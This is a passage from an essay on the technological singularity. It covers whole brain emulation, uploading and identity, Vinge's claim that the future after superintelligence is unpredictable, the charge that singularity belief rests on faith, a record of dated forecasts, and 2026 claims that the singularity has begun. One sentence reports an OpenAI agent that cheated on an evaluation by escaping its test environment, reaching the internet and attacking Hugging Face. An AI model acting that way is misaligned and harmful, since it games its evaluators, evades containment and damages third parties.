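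The theory would affect acceleration only if machines needed consciousness to be capable. Pearce thought they did, at least for understanding other minds and for navigating a complicated environment, a task he said would leave the fastest conventional supercomputer "grinding away until Doomsday". But driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic on conventional chips, and language models handle conversation well. If these systems have no experiences, as Pearce believes, then a machine can do a great deal without consciousness, and designing a better machine may not require it either.

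### Scan, model, run

Whole brain emulation would avoid the slow biological cycle by copying a brain into a computer. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, in *Embracing Competitive Balance*, says that he coined the term in 2000 to replace the vaguer "mind uploading". The process has three main steps:

1. *Scan.* Researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.
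2. *Model.* They write equations for how each neuron and connection behaves. Recordings of living brains help to set the values, because a wiring diagram does not show how strongly or how quickly a cell responds.
3. *Run.* A computer solves the equations, with a simulated or robotic body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

A brain emulation has to behave as it does for the same reasons as the original brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. A faithful emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

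The first emulation would be no more intelligent than the person scanned, so acceleration would have to come from the speed and copying that Muehlhauser and Salamon describe. A company that ran 1,000 copies of one chip designer at 100 times human speed would get 100,000 years of work every year. If the copies then designed faster chips to run on, they would enter the loop that Solomonoff described in 1985, though a shortage of chips and duplicated work could slow them, as they could any other copied program.

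### Koene's case for joining the machines

Koene supports emulation mainly because he thinks people can't control an AI more intelligent than themselves. He argues that a useful machine must learn and that learning will eventually change its goals, so a superintelligence that is both adaptable and permanently friendly is "an oxymoron". People are fairly safe from one another because billions of them have similar abilities and can resist anyone who tries to dominate. Emulated people could keep up with the machines and preserve this balance. He also thinks emulation is less likely to cause a sudden takeoff, since nobody designed the human brain to build its own successors.

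Koene's argument about learning goes too far. A system can learn new facts without changing its goals, and Omohundro's chess robot has a strong reason to protect its goal from change. If learning always altered goals, emulated people would have the same problem, particularly once they began to edit themselves. But his case doesn't require control to be impossible. If control might fail, people would be safer if some of them could match the machines.

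Philip Rubin, a cognitive scientist who wrote the commentary on Koene's chapter, doubted that copying a brain's parts would be enough. He asked what it would mean to emulate a chair. To a person a chair is a seat, but to a mouse it might be shelter from the rain, so a description of the chair alone leaves out what it is for. Rubin thought that a brain, too, depends on its body, surroundings and culture. This is a good reason to give an emulation a realistic body and world, but a weaker objection to copying an adult brain, because a lifetime of culture has already left physical traces in it.

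### Bray's objection

The biologist Dennis Bray thought the brain's chemistry was the greater difficulty. In his chapter for Eden and colleagues, he points out that a single synapse, the junction between two neurons, contains many hundreds of kinds of protein, and he asks how a few lines of code could represent it. Synapses also change constantly, and the brain's wiring changes with them.

Bray's best example is a simulation that IBM researchers presented in 2009. It had a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, about as many as a cat's brain has, or more, but the neurons were little more than switches. The program produced waves of activity but could not distinguish day from night. Bray called it less effective than an electric kettle. He did not doubt that machines could match people at almost any task, but he expected them to use methods that had little to do with the brain.

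In his printed reply, Koene distinguishes copying a brain from understanding one. An emulation has to reproduce how each neuron's output depends on its input, and many molecules may matter only through their effect on that relationship. For example, a single bit in the program might be enough to represent a molecule that switches a cell between two modes of behaviour. Koene cites two studies from 2011, one of the retina and one of the visual cortex, in which researchers recorded the activity of neurons and then mapped the same tissue. In the retina, the wiring matched the cells' behaviour.

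Koene is right that a model can leave out most of the chemistry, but researchers still have to find out which parts. A model that predicts a neuron's behaviour for a minute may still miss the slow changes that store a memory. Zanichelli and colleagues call which parts are needed a central unresolved question, and they list hormones, signalling chemicals and the brain's non-neuronal cells among the things that might be necessary. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose to settle how much detail an emulation needs by testing what it can do.

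### How far brain mapping has come

The largest complete brain maps so far are of insects. *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome* (Rivera, 2024) reported the first wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by Google, the Janelia research campus and others. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 500,000 times as many.

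*Google maps entire brain and central nervous system of adult male fruit fly*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that software engineers soon had a model based on the map playing the video games *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. This is poor evidence of emulation, because no real fly plays *Doom* for comparison. A better test would be whether the model behaves as the fly did, including when researchers silence some of its neurons.

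According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first map of a roundworm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, largely because AI now does most of the tracing. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost over $8 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

Recording brain activity is further behind. Researchers can watch nearly all of a young zebrafish's brain through changes in calcium, but these are too slow to show every signal. No method can yet record the individual signals of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Computers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, with greatly simplified neurons. But even models of the roundworm, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring biologists first mapped in the 1980s, reproduce only particular behaviours.

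Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Koene had hoped that emulation would keep pace with AI and suggested speeding up emulation rather than AI. AI has advanced faster instead, and if anyone does emulate a human brain, they will probably do it with the help of very capable machines.

### Merging with machines

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines gradually. In his 2024 book he predicts that during the 2030s, tiny robots in the brain will connect its outer layers to computers on the internet. The artificial part of each mind would then keep growing until it did most of the thinking. Koene has a similar aim and urges people to "merge with our own tools".

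The biological part of a merged mind would limit its speed. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, however fast the attached computer is. By Amdahl's law, if the biological part still did a tenth of the work, the whole mind could run at most ten times faster than before. Further progress would depend on moving more of the work to the machine and on how quickly the machine improved. Merging could therefore determine whether people take part in an intelligence explosion, but it gives little reason to expect a faster one.

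### Would the upload be the same person?

Many people who hope for uploading want to survive, so it matters to them whether the emulation would be the person scanned or only a copy. Chalmers's 2010 paper gives an argument for each answer. The argument that it would be a copy starts with a scan that leaves the original brain unharmed. The person gets up and goes home, and the upload in the computer seems to be someone else. It is then hard to see how destroying the brain during the scan could turn the upload into the original person.

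Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of the brain each month with circuits that do the same job. The patient stays awake and notices nothing, and no single operation seems to end the patient's life. The same person therefore seems to have survived after 100 months, when the whole brain is artificial. Chalmers does not claim to have settled the matter, but he says he would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were an increasingly slow biological existence.

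The philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares hopes of surviving through uploading with religious hopes in her chapter of the volume by Eden and colleagues. She also criticizes the theory behind them. Kurzweil and Moravec hold that a person is a pattern of information, which survives if something else carries the same pattern. Proudfoot objects that a computer could run two copies. If each copy is the original person, the copies are the same person as each other, even if one lives on the internet and the other in a robot near a distant star. Making only one copy doesn't solve the problem, because a second would still be possible and would have an equal claim to be the original person.

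Proudfoot considers several ways to avoid the contradiction. One, which Chalmers also suggests, is to say that a person can "survive as" two later people without being identical to either. Proudfoot objects that whatever lives on is then no longer the person who died. Upgrades are also a problem, because if a person is a pattern, any change to the pattern seems to replace her with someone else. If small changes are allowed, enough of them can turn her into someone with nothing in common with the original. The same worry applies to Chalmers's 100 operations. Kurzweil has conceded that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, though he still holds the pattern theory.

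Whether an emulated chip designer is the same person as the original doesn't affect how fast she could work or what chips her copies would design. Doubts about surviving as an emulation might discourage people from having their brains scanned, but a company that could copy minds would need only a few good volunteers.

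## Whether the future after superintelligence can be predicted

An emulated chip designer would have a familiar kind of mind, but Vernor Vinge expected minds far above the human level to be so unfamiliar that nobody could predict what would happen after they arrived. He called the event a singularity for this reason. In *Singular Visionary*, a reprint of a mid-1990s *Wired* interview, Kelly (2010) quotes him as saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". If he is right, people may still be able to estimate when superintelligence will arrive, but not what it will do.

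### The story Vinge couldn't write

Vinge came to the problem as a novelist. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee made brilliant by a link to a computer. The obvious sequel was about the first human to get the same treatment. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying something similar and sending it to the editor John W. Campbell, who rejected it, writing that "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

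An author can describe a character who is stronger than any human being, but a character's clever plan has to be one that the author could think of. The author can make the character seem smarter by spending a month on a decision that the character makes in a second, or by arranging the plot so that a wild guess turns out to be right. These tricks produce a very quick or very lucky human being rather than a mind with ideas that no human being would have.

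By 1993 Vinge thought that all writers of technically careful science fiction were hitting "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now even stories about travel between the planets seemed to belong to a time after human beings. He avoided this problem in his own novels with what he called a "magical assumption". He explains in *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in Lightspeed, that superhuman intelligence is impossible in parts of his fictional galaxy, so the characters there remain understandable.

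### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Vinge's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To predict what a mind will do, one has to be at least as intelligent as it is.
2. A superintelligence is more intelligent than any person.
3. So no person can predict what a superintelligence will do.
4. Once superintelligences exist, their actions will largely determine what happens.
5. So no person can predict what will happen after they arrive.

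The first step is the one to test, usually with the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Yudkowsky noted in 2007 that only an equally good player could predict its moves. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) turns this into a proof by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as it is, which the definition of superintelligence rules out.

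The proof works only within limits. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to activities too complicated for perfect play. At noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the best replies cannot lose to a genius. The premise also concerns only predictions made in time to be useful. A reader notes in a comment on the same page that a person with Deep Blue's program and enough paper could work out its moves by hand. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to follow one second of its search.

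Even with those limits, the premise covers only actions, and people can often predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines watching the world champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. A weak player trying to predict the next move can only guess the best move he sees, so his guess is the same whichever of the two is playing, but he still confidently expects Kasparov to win.

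Arbital adds an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are then the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have some hope of beating RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found something you missed.

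### When the goal is known, and when it isn't

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict where the car will end up without being able to predict any of the turns, because he knows where his friend wants to go and trusts him to find the way. People could similarly predict the outcome of a superintelligence's actions if they knew its goal and had good reason to think it could achieve that goal.

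Such a forecast would leave out the means, which may be what people care about most. Yampolskiy points out that there are endless ways to reach any desirable result, most of which are unsafe or have bad side effects. If a machine's goal were to end an infectious disease, one could predict that the disease would disappear without knowing whether the machine would use a vaccine or lock everyone indoors for a year.

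If the goal is unknown, even the outcome is hard to predict. A spectator who doesn't know whether a chess player is trying to win or lose can't forecast the result, however strong the player is. The rules of chess define winning, and thousands of past games show how good each player is. The first superintelligence would have no such record, and the people who built it might be wrong about its goals.

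People who could not predict exactly what a superintelligence would do would still know something about its behaviour. Arbital gives the example of a huge alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could recognise that it moved energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. Similarly, Omohundro's argument that very different goals lead to the same drives gives some reason to expect a superintelligence to gather resources, but no way to tell what it would do with them.

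### How strong a claim Vinge could make

Vinge made both stronger and weaker claims about how unpredictable the future would be after superintelligence. Replying to critics in 1998, he wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This means only that the future will be harder to predict than usual, and Hanson, one of the critics, found little to object to in it.

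A stronger claim is that nobody can predict the details, such as which inventions a superintelligence will make or what it will decide in a particular case. The chess example supports this claim but not the strongest one, that people can know nothing about what follows. Vinge came close to the strongest claim when he told Blaschke, in an interview for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side".

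Vinge's own forecasts don't fit the strongest claim, that the world after the singularity is completely unknowable. In his 1993 essay he expected superhuman minds to exchange information much faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He thought there would still be work for programs of roughly human ability, and that these might be the nearest thing left to human beings. He later said that technology after the singularity could easily give people lifespans of a thousand years. He also warned that humanity might die out. If the strongest claim were true, he would have had no grounds for these forecasts, and no way of preparing for the singularity would be better than any other.

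In 1998, Vinge told the Extropians, an email discussion list for people interested in radical technology, that he liked to speculate about the posthuman world, usually after admitting that he "shouldn't have any business doing so". He preferred to call his ideas scenarios, and said they weren't consistent with one another. Scenarios can be useful without being forecasts, but anyone who thinks some are more likely than others, as Vinge did, is claiming to know something about the future.

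### Roden's disconnection thesis

The philosopher David Roden also doubts that people can know in advance what their successors will be like, but his argument doesn't depend on intelligence. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), his chapter in the volume by Eden and colleagues, he first asks what would make a descendant of ours posthuman. He rejects the answer that posthumans would lack some human essence, such as rationality, because he doubts that humans have an essence.

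Instead he starts from what he calls the Wide Human, the network of people together with their languages, laws, cities, tools and domestic animals. Even a toothbrush belongs to it, since it depends on the network and contributes to it. A "wide descendant" is anything that a part of the network produces by technical means, or that another wide descendant produces. It becomes posthuman when technical changes let it leave the network and continue independently. Its descendants are also posthuman.

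By this definition, today's AI systems aren't posthuman, because people have to build, maintain and power them. A brilliant machine that always needed human engineers wouldn't qualify either. Roden's example is a group of descendants who no longer think in anything like sentences, and so have no beliefs such as "Lima is in Peru". They might be unable to take part in human society and gradually separate from it, as a new species separates from an old one.

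The definition leaves open what posthumans would be like, and Roden thinks nobody can fill in the details beforehand. Many unrelated technologies might cause a disconnection, and only a working prototype would prove for certain that one of them can. He therefore finds it plausible that a disconnection would be "diachronically emergent", meaning that nobody could work out the result from the starting conditions without letting the process run. His historical example is George Boole and Gottlob Frege's work on formal logic in the nineteenth century. No forecaster of the time could have predicted that it would become part of the basis of programming languages.

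Roden thinks people could study posthumans once they existed, and that some beings might be able to communicate with both humans and posthumans, so he doesn't conclude that posthumans would be unknowable in principle. But this leaves an ethical problem, which he calls the posthuman impasse. It would be irresponsible for people to ignore whether the beings their technology leads to would be good, but they can't judge this in advance. Since they could judge only after posthumans appeared, he argues, they have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves.

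Roden considers the objection that people should take precautions instead. The strictest precautionary principle forbids anything with uncertain long-term effects, but that would rule out nearly every technology, as well as giving up technology. A more moderate principle requires some evidence of harm before forbidding something, and Roden expects that evidence to appear only when a disconnection is close. He concludes that working towards posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution.

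This conclusion is hard to accept because posthumans would by definition no longer depend on people, so if they turned out badly, it might be too late to do anything about it. Roden's account also suggests a safer course, studying the prototypes and stopping before anything becomes independent. His example from logic shows that forecasts fail when the technology is a century away, but they can improve as it gets closer. Boole couldn't have foreseen programming, but Turing, who had worked with early computers, predicted in 1951 that machines would outstrip human powers.

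### Physics, economics and competition

However intelligent a machine is, it has to obey the laws of physics. If nothing travels faster than light, a machine built in 2040 can't affect a star 100 light years away before 2140. Yampolskiy quotes a similar example from chemistry, that no mind, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued in 1998 that people can at least exclude some futures in this way.

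These limits are only as reliable as the science behind them. People in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated the abilities of the twentieth, and Yampolskiy quotes a question about why we should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. Modern physics has passed far more demanding tests than medieval ideas about nature, so its main prohibitions will probably hold. But they rule out very little that matters to daily life. The speed-of-light limit, for example, doesn't determine whether people will flourish or whether there will be any people at all.

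Economics may narrow the range further. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Nick Bostrom argues that if many independent superintelligences compete, some of their behaviour should follow from economic rationality. Those that waste resources will tend to lose ground to those that don't, whatever they think. Bostrom suspects that there might be no such competition. He suggests that one could then predict a good deal from the values of the people who build the superintelligence, because it would have the power to make the world fit those values. Such predictions would hold only if the builders succeeded in giving it the values they intended.

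On the Extropians list, Hal Finney questioned the popular comparison of people facing posthumans to insects facing people. Butterflies know nothing about human society, but they avoid large animals, which protects them from people trying to catch them. Lice and cockroaches do well around people. Finney concluded that people might similarly predict the few aspects of posthuman behaviour that affected them directly. His examples are encouraging partly because he chose insects that have survived. Avoiding large animals could not have saved the Xerces blue butterfly, which died out when San Francisco spread over the sand dunes where it lived.

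### Mark Twain and the goldfish

People who lived before earlier revolutions could not foresee their effects either. No hunter could have predicted that planting seeds would lead to tax records. If that is all Vinge means, the arrival of superintelligence would be one more revolution whose effects nobody could foresee.

Vinge answered in the Lightspeed interview that the results of earlier inventions were unexpected but could be understood. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the present, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought that people would be in the goldfish's position after the singularity. A mind that was merely faster than a human one, which he called "weak superhumanity", wouldn't be enough to put them there. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive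 at a single human insight.

This changes the subject from prediction to understanding. Being able to understand a world doesn't make it predictable, since Twain could have understood the twenty-first century but would have predicted it badly. The chess spectator can also predict who will win without understanding the moves.

Hanson disputed the comparison with goldfish. As Vinge summarised the objection, a creature with a human level of thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Goldfish seem to have no abstract ideas, whereas people have language and can build up explanations over generations. Chess offers some support for this view, since grandmasters have studied the games of the program AlphaZero and adopted ideas from them that they hadn't found for themselves. But chess has simple rules, and a superintelligence might use ideas that take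 longer than a lifetime to learn. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition.

He also accepted that the difficulty depends on who is trying to understand. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge recalled a conversation with Hans Moravec at a 1982 conference. Moravec agreed with nearly everything Vinge said but saw no need for the word "singularity", since the change would seem smooth to anyone whose own intelligence was rising with it. "I intend to ride that curve," Moravec said. Vinge conceded that his claim might not matter if people became more intelligent along the way. But they would need time to do so, and he thought the whole transition might take about a hundred hours.

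## The charge of faith, the record of predictions and the claims of 2026

The singularity sounds to some critics like an article of faith, because it is supposed to change everything but nobody can describe it in advance. Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher and logician, makes this charge most carefully with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden and colleagues. They call belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning that believers rely on faith where they ought to have evidence, but they don't claim that the belief is false.

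### Weighty, unseen and far off

Bringsjord and his co-authors begin with events that are important, unseen and distant in time, taking the Christian miracles as their model. The Resurrection would change how a reasonable person lives, nobody alive witnessed it, and it happened long ago if it happened at all. Machines vastly more intelligent than people have the same features, except that they lie in the future. Bringsjord and his co-authors give believers a generous deadline of a century for such machines to appear.

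A person can hold such a belief in three ways. Rationalists have a valid argument with acceptable premises. Empiricists have observed what they believe in, or reason from what they have observed. Fideists believe even though every argument they can offer has at least one premise with no more evidence for it than against it.

Bringsjord and his co-authors grade the premises on a scale borrowed from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The evidence is evenly balanced at the midpoint, and the levels above it are probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident and certain. It is certain that 1 = 1, and evident that there is a coffee cup on the desk in front of you. The premises need only be probable for believers to escape the charge of fideism.

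The chapter then grades Chalmers's three-step argument for superintelligence. Most of the criticism concerns the first premise, that people will build human-level AI:

- It isn't certain, because one can deny it without contradiction. Human minds might compute things that no ordinary computer can.
- It isn't beyond reasonable doubt, because some researchers think that minds really do this. (The works cited here are Bringsjord's own.)
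- It isn't evident, because in 2012 a bright toddler could hold a better conversation than any machine, and no machine could write the simple programs that teachers set for beginners when given only a mathematical description of the task.
- It isn't even probable, because researchers have worked on mechanical reasoning since Aristotle and have still not matched a mediocre novice programmer.

Bringsjord and his co-authors admit that the last point "isn't much of an argument", so they add another, that believers never explain what a superhuman machine would have that people lack. They argue that speed is not enough, because we would not be very impressed by aliens who played perfect chess by running a method we already know on faster hardware. In their view, people who can't say what the difference is have no right to expect it.

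Vinge replied that strict proof is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future have to compare scenarios and watch for signs of each. He thought some faith did no harm, since entrepreneurs without it would fail less often but also invent less. His minimum standard for superhuman intelligence was a machine that could pass the Turing test (convincing a judge in typed conversation that it is human) and then run much faster. He suspected that the computers of 2012 could already compete with people at writing simple programs from a mathematical description.

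The futurist Michael Anissimov argued against the idea that minds can do what computers can't, which he saw as one more attempt to make people special, like the belief in an immaterial soul. Most cognitive scientists think that intelligence consists of many rough but workable algorithms, and according to a widely accepted thesis in computer science, an ordinary computer can run any algorithm.

Anissimov's reply doesn't make the first premise certain, but believers only need it to be probable, and the evidence for that is now much stronger. AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they converse better than toddlers do. The chapter's doubts about the later steps hold up better, because human-level AI could arrive without leading to anything far beyond it.

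The chapter's lowest standard is also too easy to meet. If each of Chalmers's three steps has a 60% chance of happening given the one before, all the premises are probable, but the chance of completing all three is only about 22%. A believer could meet the standard and still be wrong to expect superintelligence.

### Religious hopes

In her chapter on uploading, Diane Proudfoot draws a broader comparison with religion. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley called for "a new religion" allied with science. Proudfoot thinks Kurzweil, Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler have supplied one, which she calls "techno-supernaturalism". In it, a program replaces the soul, simulation replaces resurrection, and superintelligent machines replace God. Moravec and Tipler expect such machines to recreate everyone who has ever lived.

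Writers on posthumanity and on religion both promise a bliss that is hard to describe. Nick Bostrom wrote that posthumans would have feelings that are far beyond human ones and that people have no words for. The twelfth-century rabbi Maimonides wrote that nobody on earth can comprehend the bliss of the soul in the world to come.

To help explain why people believe, Proudfoot cites a psychological theory that people who know they will die protect themselves from terror by believing in immortality and in powerful beings who will keep them safe. *The Singularity Cult* (Horgan, 2025) makes a cruder charge of the same kind. John Horgan, a science writer, debated Kurzweil before hundreds of "true believers" in 2008, and says he used to find the cult funny but is now scared of it.

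These explanations may be correct, but people who fear death can still be right about computers. Proudfoot accepts that her account of the motive doesn't show that the singularity hypothesis is false. Her account also fits only some believers, since fear of death hardly explains why others expect the machines to kill everyone.

She also asks how a future machine could work out the details of a forgotten life when the surviving traces fit countless different pasts, and why it would want to, since people feel no duty to bring back their own primate ancestors. She finds faith in Kurzweil's own reasoning, because he would accept an upload as conscious if it passed a suitable Turing test, although he thinks no objective test can detect consciousness.

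In the printed reply, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen complained of philosophical nitpicking about personal identity but agreed about the religious parallels. He thought even atheists might absorb the idea of an afterlife and then look for a scientific version of it.

Proudfoot's objections are strong against the promise of resurrection, but they don't affect Good's argument, which makes no such promise. Horgan's evidence bears more directly on Kurzweil's general law of acceleration. Horgan told the 2008 audience that medicine had made little or no headway against cancer and schizophrenia. He was too harsh on cancer research, since the American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, but that decline is not exponential progress.

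### A panel of experts at Asilomar

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a group of leading AI researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. After months of discussion they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying DNA. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who chaired the panel, wrote an interim report that Eden and colleagues reprint.

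The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, of a "coming singularity" and of any large-scale loss of control over machines. Its members suggested that AI researchers tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were and explain why scientists were not worried about them. Some members also wanted research to define an intelligence explosion more clearly and to distinguish different kinds.

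The people who made this judgement knew the field well, but the interim report doesn't give their reasons. Their mood may have influenced them. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI researchers openly called progress somewhat disappointing, and Itamar Arel replied that the report reflected this frustration. He warned that dismissing human-level AI could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

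The panel did better on nearer-term problems. It warned that criminals and hostile governments might one day use AI in malware that learned about its targets, and it recommended starting work on defences before such malware existed.

### The record of dated forecasts

Believers who give dates for the singularity make predictions that can be tested, unlike most articles of faith. The table lists the best-known forecasts and two less familiar ones.

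| Forecaster | What he predicted | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | More probably than not, an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century | Did not happen |
| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers powerful enough for human-level AI by 2010 | Hardware arrived early, by his estimate of what was needed, but human-level AI did not follow by then |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years; he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | The 30 years ended in 2023 without it; the longer window has four years left |
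| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity in 2021 | Did not happen |
| Moravec, 1999 | Human-level machines by 2040, and machines far beyond that by 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Hardware with the computing capacity of a human brain by 2010 | About a year late, by his later estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations a second |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in 2045, with human intelligence multiplied a billionfold | Open |

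Moravec and Kurzweil were roughly right about hardware, where they were forecasting a measured trend. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure of 10¹³ calculations a second by 2002. The forecasts of machine minds whose dates have passed were all too early, probably in part because nobody knew how long the software would take once the hardware existed.

Good's forecast is hard to call simply wrong, because he said only that the machine was more probable than not. A 2007 forecast by Ben Goertzel is even harder to call wrong, because he thought the singularity could come by about 2016 if there was a coordinated effort, and there was no such effort.

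In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) reported that friends had begun to ask whether the singularity was on schedule. He did not change his predicted dates, and he still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome for the near future, barring a catastrophe. He died in 2024, before the last years of the period he had predicted.

Kurzweil has made a strong and a weaker forecast for 2029. The strong one, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, is that AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". The weaker one is that a machine will pass the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Kurzweil's 2029 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews, a much harder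 test. The strong forecast also includes everything people do with their hands, which robots are a long way from matching.

In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86% accurate, though some independent estimates are much lower. Even 86% accuracy would be weak evidence for his prediction of a singularity in 2045, because the predictions he scored came due within about a decade and mostly concerned ordinary products.

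Other forecasters expect a longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), published in June, reports a poll from April and May on when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. Good's standard is higher, so by these forecasts his machine should come no earlier. But the panel answered before AI's most striking results in mathematics, and some members may since have changed their minds.

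### "We have entered the singularity"

Several technology executives say that the singularity has begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), published in *Fortune*, collects their statements. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered it on 1 January and that they had been running the company on that basis since. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, placing humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

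Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman means a gradual process. In his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman argued that AI would keep gaining abilities and that people would come to treat each one as routine. He also wrote in the essay that "the takeoff has started", so by his account the process was under way more than six months before the Collisons' date.

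Musk repeated his claim in July, replying to a post about recent advances in AI, including an accident at OpenAI. To cheat on an evaluation, an agent running on two of the company's models had broken out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

The Collisons reported that the number of companies formed through Stripe's service for setting up businesses had more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, and the typical new customer was earning 50% more than the previous year's new customers had at the same stage. Stripe's popularity could explain part of this. Census data show a real but smaller change, a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025 with little growth in the formation of larger ones. AI seems to be making it easier to run a business alone, but national productivity figures still show no acceleration.

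### Clark's lecture to the IMF

On 17 October, in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made the fullest case that the singularity has begun. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He believes that convincing evidence of its start appeared in 2026.

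Clark's evidence comes from several fields. Researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find possible drugs, some of which are already in trials. AI systems can increasingly run laboratory equipment without help. At Anthropic, researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. Clark stresses most that largely the same models do all this work, so an improvement in one model can help many sciences at once.

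The code figure is weaker evidence than it looks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so most of the extra code had not led to faster progress.

Mathematics provides the best evidence. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. As many as 10,000 agents worked on it. On 6 October the company released 722 papers by a model that was not yet public, addressing more than 370 open problems. The papers included work on three more Millennium problems: the Riemann hypothesis, the Hodge conjecture, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with AI followed in November.

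Kahn reports that some mathematicians are grieving over lost chances for human achievement. Others point out that people will need months or years to understand the proofs. So in mathematics, AI has produced results faster than people can absorb them, as Clark's definition describes. But Clark applies the definition to science as a whole, and his evidence there is mostly early signs. In the lecture he told his audience to expect the whole pace of science to speed up "in the coming years".

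### The older definitions

None of these statements describes a machine that meets Good's criterion of far surpassing the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. AI can solve problems that the best mathematicians could not, and Clark says it programs better than the vast majority of engineers. At Anthropic, though, it still needed human help with the most important parts of training new models, which is enough to disqualify it under Good's definition.

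Vinge's criterion is almost as strict. In his 2010 notes he describes creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Clark quotes Vinge's 1993 essay in support, but the sentence he quotes begins "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Clark keeps the faster progress without requiring that a greater intelligence drive it. His version is close to Ulam's 1958 sentence about ever faster technology, an idea Vinge had tried to separate from his own.

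Vinge also expected people to lose the ability to predict the future. Altman says the singularity will be "hugely positive, awesome for the world", but nobody could know that if Vinge was right.

The executives can find some support in another of Vinge's talks, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), where he allowed for a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people may dispute. If that is happening, 2026 could turn out to be an early year of it. But a claim that the singularity has begun is then almost impossible to refute during the transition. Quiroz-Gutierrez makes a similar point about Altman's version, in which anyone can count each new AI ability as a further sign.

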